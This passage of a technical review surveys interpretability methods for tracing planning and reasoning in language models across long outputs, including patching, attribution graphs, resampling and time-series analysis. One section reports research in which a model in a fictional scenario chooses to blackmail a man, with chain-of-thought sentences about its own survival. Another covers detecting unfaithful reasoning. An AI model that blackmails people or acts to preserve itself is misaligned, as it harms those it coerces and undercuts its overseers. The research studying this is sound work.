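- The model with 14 billion chose it in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it.

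Attribution graphs showed "accountant" features feeding into features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero lowered the probability of a correct "an". Multiplying them by five raised it sharply in cases the models had got wrong, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while multiplying random features did not help. The effects became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so the planned word acts largely through intermediate features. The text was fixed throughout, and the score covered one token.

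For couplets, researchers reduced the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line, boosted those for a new one, and let the model write the second line. The largest model produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. It rhymed only about 60 percent of ordinary couplets, so this is reasonable evidence of planning.

Backward planning requires the new line to lead up to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then had the model finish each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It succeeded about equally often with both, so the steered line seems to have led up to the new rhyme no better than the original did. Lindsey and colleagues give no comparable figure for Haiku.

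The graphs suggest that a model can rhyme without planning the line. Late in the second line, features that indicate the line is about to end make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. This is consistent with the results in Qwen3-32B, where patches at the newline fail because the first line's rhyme word remains the source. In a few couplets, the larger models had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night". Steering with these features in short stories sometimes produced a whole fitting phrase, more often in larger models.

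### Steps of a deduction

In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied longer outputs in which a model applies rules to facts. The facts are letters, and a rule might derive D from A. The prompt includes worked examples, and the model writes out each step before answering.

The researchers fed correct reasoning to several models and recorded the probability of each token. The probabilities were lowest at three kinds of decision: which fact to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply. For each kind, the researchers made corrupted prompts of the same length as the originals, with a fact or rule changed so that a different token was correct. They then kept the earlier reasoning fixed and patched attention heads at the token just before the decision.

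In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching the top 30 of 1,024 heads restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing facts and rules. Across the models, patching the same proportion of heads restored roughly 60 to 85 percent of the logit difference for deciding when to stop adding facts. The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt are in earlier layers, and this function is more widely distributed.

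Nguyen and colleagues also had the models generate complete solutions with about 3 percent of heads set to zero. On the artificial problems, the share of correct steps fell to nearly zero, although the output stayed in the right format. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did much less damage.

This second experiment covers whole chains of reasoning, but the heads were zeroed at every token, including while the model read the problem. In one of the paper's examples, the model can no longer take in the facts it was given. The experiment therefore can't show how disturbing one decision affects the next. Zeroing heads can also damage the model more generally, and accuracy on MMLU fell too, though by less.

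### Joining graphs across sentences and lines

Attribution graphs can cover a longer text if researchers build one at selected points and combine the results. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, did this to detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Their method, CIE-Scorer, works in four steps:

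1. In each sentence, discard the tokens about which the model was most certain. Replace each remaining token with an alternative, regenerate the rest of the sentence, and measure how much its meaning and the model's later predictions change.
2. Keep the few tokens with the highest importance, $I = N(1 + \beta H)$, where $N$ is the size of that change, $H$ is the model's uncertainty and $\beta$ is a constant. Build one attribution graph per sentence, aimed at the last of these tokens.
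3. Compress each graph into a vector, and link the vectors into a network of sentences.
4. Build a second network from the model's layer-15 activations on the same sentences. A large distance between the two networks counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

On four datasets with human labels, CIE-Scorer was right 69 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 53 to 74 percent for a language model acting as judge. It traced 62 to 69 percent fewer tokens than a method that traces every token, which ran out of memory on two of the datasets.

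However, the joined network is not a causal graph of the whole chain, because Shen and colleagues link each sentence to the next, and link sentences with similar vectors, without testing whether one influenced the other. If each graph takes only the question and its own sentence as input, as their notation suggests, it can't show the influence of earlier sentences. The network for the "stated" reasoning also comes from the model's activations, and the researchers train the comparison on labelled examples. The accuracy shows that the graphs contain useful signals, but not that the method has recovered the model's actual reasoning.

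He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, built a graph for each line of short programs written by Gemma-2-2B-IT. They summarised each graph with numbers such as how many features it contains and how much influence comes from error nodes, then trained a classifier on these numbers to predict whether the line was correct. To keep tracing manageable, they skipped prompts longer than 550 characters (probably fewer than 200 tokens) and kept at most 8,192 features per graph.

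The classifier ranked a wrong line as riskier than a correct one 80 percent of the time in Python, 72 percent in C++ and 68 percent in Java, where guessing would give 50 percent. Measures based on the model's confidence stayed below 60 percent. But once a line violated the task, the labelling rule marked all later lines as wrong too. Later lines have longer prompts, which tend to activate more features, so the classifier may partly be detecting how far into the program a line comes. Comparing it with a classifier that uses only the line number would show whether it is.

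He and colleagues also report an intervention. In a binary search, the model wrote `high = mid`, which can make the program loop forever. When they suppressed one feature and let the model continue, it wrote `high = mid - 1` and finished the program correctly. They describe this one case in detail and give no overall success rate.

### Replacing a sentence and resampling the rest

Tests on the text itself reach much further. To measure the importance of a sentence $S_i$, Bogdan and colleagues compare the final answers of 100 continuations that keep it with those of 100 that start again just before it:

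$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the answer when the original sentence $S_i$ is kept, $A'$ is the answer when a new sentence $T_i$ replaces it, and the condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ excludes replacements that mean nearly the same thing.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, overlooking that the leading 6 needs only three. Its chance of eventually reaching the right answer, 19, declined until sentence 13, where it proposed converting the number to decimal, and then rose steeply. Making the model answer immediately after each sentence would not have revealed the effect of sentence 13, because the model had not yet done the calculation. Across the 20 chains, sentences in which the model planned or expressed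 doubt mattered more on average than those in which it calculated.

After deleting a sentence from a model's chain of thought, Macar and colleagues resample each time its content returns and count the rounds needed to keep it out. They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail a man over an affair. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed how often it chose blackmail. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Part of this effect is to be expected, since a chain of thought without such a plan is less likely to end in blackmail.

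The effect of replacing a sentence also depends on where the replacement comes from. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other chains changed the outcome little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. This resembles the problem of unnatural activations in patching, because a model may ignore or correct text that it would never have written there.

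The closest parallel to activation patching is copying text from one prompt into another. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 chains of thought that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, usually with no sudden jump. Some increase was inevitable because they had selected chains that ended in that answer. Still, the gradual rise suggests that the hint influences many small choices throughout the chain.

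None of these resampling tests identifies the heads or features responsible. Bogdan and colleagues found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and removing them hurt accuracy more than removing random heads. But the attention a sentence received from these heads correlated only weakly (0.22) with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling.

The table compares the main experiments by how much of the output they left free to change.

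| Experiment | Changed or traced | Held fixed | Generated anew | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, addition | Every edge, by estimate | Prompt and correct earlier digits | Nothing | Every token of the answer |
| Lindsey and colleagues, injection | Features at the newline | First line | Second line | Last word |
| *Where's the Plan?* | Residual stream at one position | First line | Second line | Rhyme |
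| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | Features at the end of line one | First line | Second line | Rhyme |
| Nguyen and colleagues, patching | Heads before a decision | Prompt and earlier reasoning | Nothing | One token |
| Nguyen and colleagues, removal | Heads at every token | Prompt | Whole solution | Steps or final answer |
| Shen and colleagues | One graph per sentence | Recorded reasoning | Sentence endings, to select tokens | One token per sentence |
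| He and colleagues, graphs | One graph per line | Task and earlier code | Nothing | One position per line |
| Bogdan and colleagues | One sentence | Text before it | Rest of a chain of about 4,200 tokens | Final answer |
| Macar and colleagues, blackmail | One sentence and its later repeats | Text before it | Rest of the chain | Final decision |

Researchers could combine the two approaches by patching one head at one point in a long chain of reasoning and resampling everything after it, but this would take a lot of computation. If detecting a modest effect takes 1,000 continuations of 2,100 tokens each, testing all 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter model at a single position would require generating more than 2 billion tokens. Researchers could first use fixed text to pick a few candidate heads and resample only for those, but they might then miss heads that act mainly by changing which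 words the model writes next.

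## Measuring internal activity over time

Patching a head and resampling the rest of a reply shows whether the final answer changes, but not what happens inside the model before it reaches that answer. Some researchers therefore record activations at every generation step and analyse them as a time series, much as neuroscientists do with brain recordings. This is the most direct way to describe how generation unfolds over time.

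### An index borrowed from neuroscience

Ugail and Howard tried this with GPT-2-medium, a 345-million-parameter model from 2019 with 24 blocks, each made up of an attention layer and an MLP. The model wrote 256 tokens per run, with 15 runs in each of five conditions:

- **Complex:** the prompt asks for a proof, a plan or an explanation.
- **Repetition:** the prompt asks for the same word or phrase over and over.
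- **Noisy:** the prompts are the complex ones, but the sampling settings make unlikely tokens much more common.
- **Heads removed:** the prompts are again complex, and blocks 20 to 23 each lack 12 of their 16 heads.
- **Weight noise:** the prompts are complex, and the weights in blocks 20 to 23 contain added random noise.

At each step, Ugail and Howard saved 32 randomly chosen channels (entries of the hidden state) from each of blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10. Each run therefore produced 128 series of 256 numbers.

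They then calculated two properties of these series. One is long-range correlation, or whether a channel that rises above its average tends to stay there. Detrended fluctuation analysis measures this by adding up a channel's deviations from its mean and cutting the running total into windows of $s$ tokens. It fits a straight line in each window and finds the typical distance $F(s)$ from the line. The exponent $H$ describes how this distance grows with the window:

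$$F(s) \propto s^{H}$$

If $F$ doubles when the window becomes four times as long, $H$ is 0.5, the value for uncorrelated numbers. Higher values mean that deviations persist. Ugail and Howard used windows of only 4 to 32 tokens, though, and with windows that short even uncorrelated numbers score about 0.56 or slightly more. They averaged $H$ over the channels and converted it into a score that peaks at 0.7, a value typical of people who are awake:

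$$H_{\text{eff}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(H-0.7)^2}{2 \times 0.15^2}\right)$$

The other property, metastability, is how much the coordination between channels varies. They filtered each channel to keep cycles of about 7 to 20 tokens, which gives it a phase $\theta_i(t)$, its position in the cycle at token $t$. With $C$ channels, the synchrony is

$$R(t) = \left|\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{i\theta_i(t)}\right|$$

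This is 1 when all channels peak together and close to 0 when their phases are spread evenly. Metastability, $M$, is the standard deviation of $R$ over the run. The combined index gives the two properties equal weight:

$$\Psi' = \tfrac{1}{2}H_z + \tfrac{1}{2}M_z$$

Here $H_z$ and $M_z$ are the number of standard deviations that $H_{\text{eff}}$ and $M$ lie from their averages over all 75 runs. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the other runs in the experiment.

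### What the index distinguished

The table shows the averages. The last column uses only the channels from blocks 1 and 4.

| Condition | $H$ | $M$ | Index | Index, early blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 | 0.196 |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 | −0.787 |
| Noisy | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 | −0.048 |
| Heads removed | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 | 0.444 |
| Weight noise | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 | 0.194 |

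Complex prompts scored highest and repetition lowest, and the condition explained 18 percent of the variation between runs. After correction for multiple comparisons, the complex condition differed significantly only from the noisy one, a large effect with the two averages 1.82 standard deviations apart. The complex average was 0.90 standard deviations above the average for repetition, 0.60 above removed heads and 0.58 above weight noise.

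The standard errors in the paper imply a $t$ statistic of about 7.9 for the comparison between complex prompts and repetition, but the paper gives 2.48, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

There is a more basic problem with metastability. If the phases of $C$ channels have nothing to do with each other, $R$ still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{4-\pi}{4C}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.858}{512}} \approx 0.041$$

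for 128 channels. The measured values run from 0.039 to 0.041, so they are no evidence that the channels coordinate at all. Small differences between conditions could still be real, but it is hard to interpret them as changes in flexible coordination.

Ugail and Howard also recalculated the index from random subsets of the channels, and the broad pattern held. These checks reuse the same 75 runs, so they show that the choice of channels matters little but don't test whether the result would recur with new text. In the early blocks, the model with missing heads scored well above the intact one. Ugail and Howard acknowledge this reversal but describe the order of the conditions as stable.

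### Damage above the recorded blocks

The reversal is odd because the damage was in blocks 20 to 23, and neither a forward pass nor the key-value cache carries information back to earlier blocks. The damage could therefore reach blocks 1 to 10 only by changing which tokens the model wrote. An intact GPT-2 given the damaged model's text would produce the same recordings. Ugail and Howard accept that the text probably carried the effect and suggest recording from the damaged blocks as well.

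The problem extends to the other conditions, in which the network was intact and only the prompts and sampling differed. All five sets of recordings show what the lower half of an ordinary GPT-2 computes on different kinds of text. The index might just be detecting that the noisy text is jumbled. A useful control would be to calculate the index from the token embeddings, before any block has processed them. If the conditions were just as distinct there, we would learn little from the index about the model's internal processing.

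The settings are also hard to justify for a language model. Nothing suggests that 0.7 is a healthy value of $H$ for a transformer, and Ugail and Howard recommend trying other frequency bands but report only one. Each set had ten prompts, so at least 5 of the 15 runs in a condition repeated a prompt, yet the statistical tests treat all runs as independent. GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, so asking it for a rigorous proof may not make it reason. The study usefully demonstrates how to apply such measures, but it is weak evidence that reasoning has its own pattern of activity.

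### Phases in written reasoning

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the final-layer state of eight larger models at the end of each sentence in about 9,800 pieces of reasoning. They split each change in state between sentences into drift, which is predictable from the current state, and diffusion, the random remainder. Suppose the state is a single number, currently 4, and drift moves it halfway to 10. The expected next value is 7, so if the actual value is 7.3, the extra 0.3 is diffusion.

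A single linear rule for the drift explained about 51 percent of the variation in the next state. Its errors fell into clusters, so Carson and Reisizadeh let the model switch between four phases with different rules:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + V\big(M_z V^{\top} h_t + b_z\big) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $z$ is the current phase, $M_z$ and $b_z$ set its drift, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the diffusion. The matrix $V$ limits the drift to 40 directions, which contain about half the variance of the states. This version explained 68 percent on new trajectories. The names of the phases, such as "answer synthesis", are interpretations of the clusters.

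The rules carry over better to new tasks than to new models. Rules fitted to Llama-2-70B on school maths explained 73 percent of the variation on that task and 65 percent on another, but only 48 percent when Mistral-7B did the maths. In a separate test, Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misinformation into chains of about 50 sentences to see whether the rules could predict if Llama-2-70B would end up accepting the false claim, which a trace of one token does not predict. A three-phase version of the rules was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a single linear rule.

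Such patterns need to be compared with a baseline. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) measured the direction of each move between the final-layer states of successive tokens, in more than 25,000 chains of thought from two Llama models. Each move tended to partly reverse the one before, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.4 in every subject and at both model sizes. Unrelated states would give −0.5, because the state shared by two successive moves is added in the first and subtracted in the second. Anderson suggests that attention and MLPs push the state in opposite directions, but much of the reversal may just reflect how different neighbouring tokens are.

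### Movement through layers

A "trajectory" can also run through the layers of a single pass. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, gave models a question with a candidate answer already written and recorded how much each layer changed the residual stream:

$$d_{t,\ell} = h_{t,\ell+1} - h_{t,\ell}$$

They put these changes in one long sequence, going through all the layers at one token before moving to the next, so 20 tokens and 32 layers give 640 vectors. They then trained a small recurrent network to tell valid answers from invalid ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained on one set of science questions was 79.3 percent accurate on eight other datasets, compared with 70.5 percent for a linear probe. Accuracy was 73.7 percent with only the final token's path through the layers, and 70.4 percent with only one middle layer across all tokens. When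 they trained on an easier set of questions, the final token alone did almost as well as the full sequence, at 76.1 percent compared with 76.3 percent.

Most of the useful signal seems to come from movement through layers. The model didn't write the answers, so the experiment can't show how its activity develops during generation.

### How far ahead the prompt's activations are informative

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, did follow generated tokens. They compressed all the activations on the prompt below the last layer into one of a limited number of codes, $Z_A$, and did the same for the final-layer state at a later generated token, $Z_B$. The mutual information between the codes is

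$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If each code has two equally likely values, knowing one code gives one bit of information about the other when the codes always match, and none when they are independent.

In small models trained on an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In models trained to find paths through a graph, it stayed high. On short paths, it was higher for the second intermediate stop than for the first. In the short-path task, the activations of a model trained in the usual way carried 7.6 times as much information about a correct path the model didn't take as about an incorrect one.

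These figures are averages over many prompts, so they can't describe a single reply. They also don't show that the model uses what it computed on the prompt, since it may attend to earlier text again and compute something afresh, as Qwen3-32B seems to do with rhymes.

### Small changes and the first different token

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, come closer to a causal test. They made tiny random changes to a prompt's embeddings in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and compared pairs of runs, always choosing the most probable token. In a chaotic system, a small difference grows roughly as

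$$\delta(k) \approx \delta(0)\,e^{\lambda k}$$

after $k$ steps, where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the difference grows 2.7-fold in ten steps.

The language model's runs diverged less smoothly. In about 90 percent of pairs, both runs wrote the same tokens for a while, and the difference between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly moved far apart. Jaca and colleagues therefore prefer to count the tokens before the first mismatch. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studies a system without this jump, in which the model receives an average of the possible tokens' embeddings instead of the single chosen token it receives in ordinary text generation.

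Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back the model could attend. With a window of intermediate length, the altered prompt often left the window before any token had changed, so the runs never diverged. A change can therefore remain in the stored activations for a time without affecting the output, then either disappear or alter everything that follows.

### Patching once and following the difference

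Time-series measures can show how long a difference lasts, when activity enters a new phase, and how much runs differ from each other. They can't identify the component responsible, but patching is meant to do that, so the two methods would work well together.

Research on steering, which adds a vector to activations to change a model's behaviour, shows why the combination is worth trying. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) found that steering only the last token of the prompt often kept much of the effect of steering every token. Steering that one token could even change the format of the final answer after long reasoning. They leave open whether the effect persists through a lasting internal state or through the generated text.

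Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, separated the influence of stored keys and values from that of the generated text for a vector that shortens Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning when added at paragraph breaks. Vitenko ran 789 finished answers through the model with and without the vector, keeping the tokens the same. For tokens right after a steered break, the vector changed the probability by a median factor of 793. For all other tokens, the median ratio was 1.00, and 99.1 percent of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2. The stored keys and values therefore had little effect on most tokens, and the generated text probably carried most of the influence. But the vector enters at layer 20 of 28, so it changes the cache only in the layers above. A patch in an early layer might have a larger effect through the cache.

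An experiment that joins patching and time series could go like this:

1. Use a trace to choose a component that seems to matter at one step of a recorded reply.
2. Patch it at that step only, and sample 100 continuations, the number Bogdan and colleagues used for each sentence.
3. Sample 100 more without a patch, and 100 with a random change of the same size.
4. Record the residual stream at a few layers at every later step in all three groups.

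The distance between a patched and an unpatched run would be misleading, because random sampling alone also drives runs apart. A better measure compares the groups:

$$D(k) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|x-y\| - \mathbb{E}\|x-x'\| - \mathbb{E}\|y-y'\|$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are states from two patched runs, $k$ steps after the patch, and $y$ and $y'$ are states from two unpatched runs. If patched and unpatched states are on average 10 apart, and states within each group are on average 9 apart, $D$ is 2 × 10 − 9 − 9 = 2. If all three averages are 10, $D$ is 0 and the patch no longer has a detectable effect, even if individual replies look very different.

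Two further runs of the experiment would show whether the effect persists through the cache or the text. In the first, the researcher applies the patch but keeps the recorded text, which isolates the effect of the cache. In the second, the researcher lets the patched model choose its next token, then rebuilds the cache from the tokens alone and continues without the patch, which isolates the effect of the text. If $D(k)$ is as large in the second run as it is when the altered cache is left in place, the choice of that one token explains the lasting difference.

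At 500 tokens per continuation, the four sampled groups require 200,000 tokens for each component, so testing ten candidate components would take about 2 million. The final answers also need scoring, since a large $D$ might reflect only a change of style. Damirchi and colleagues propose something similar for fixed answers, patching components to see which ones change their classifier's score. A small $D$ also needs checking, because the model may have returned to its original idea in other words. A researcher could repeat the patch and count how many times it takes before the difference lasts, as Macar and colleagues did with deleted sentences.
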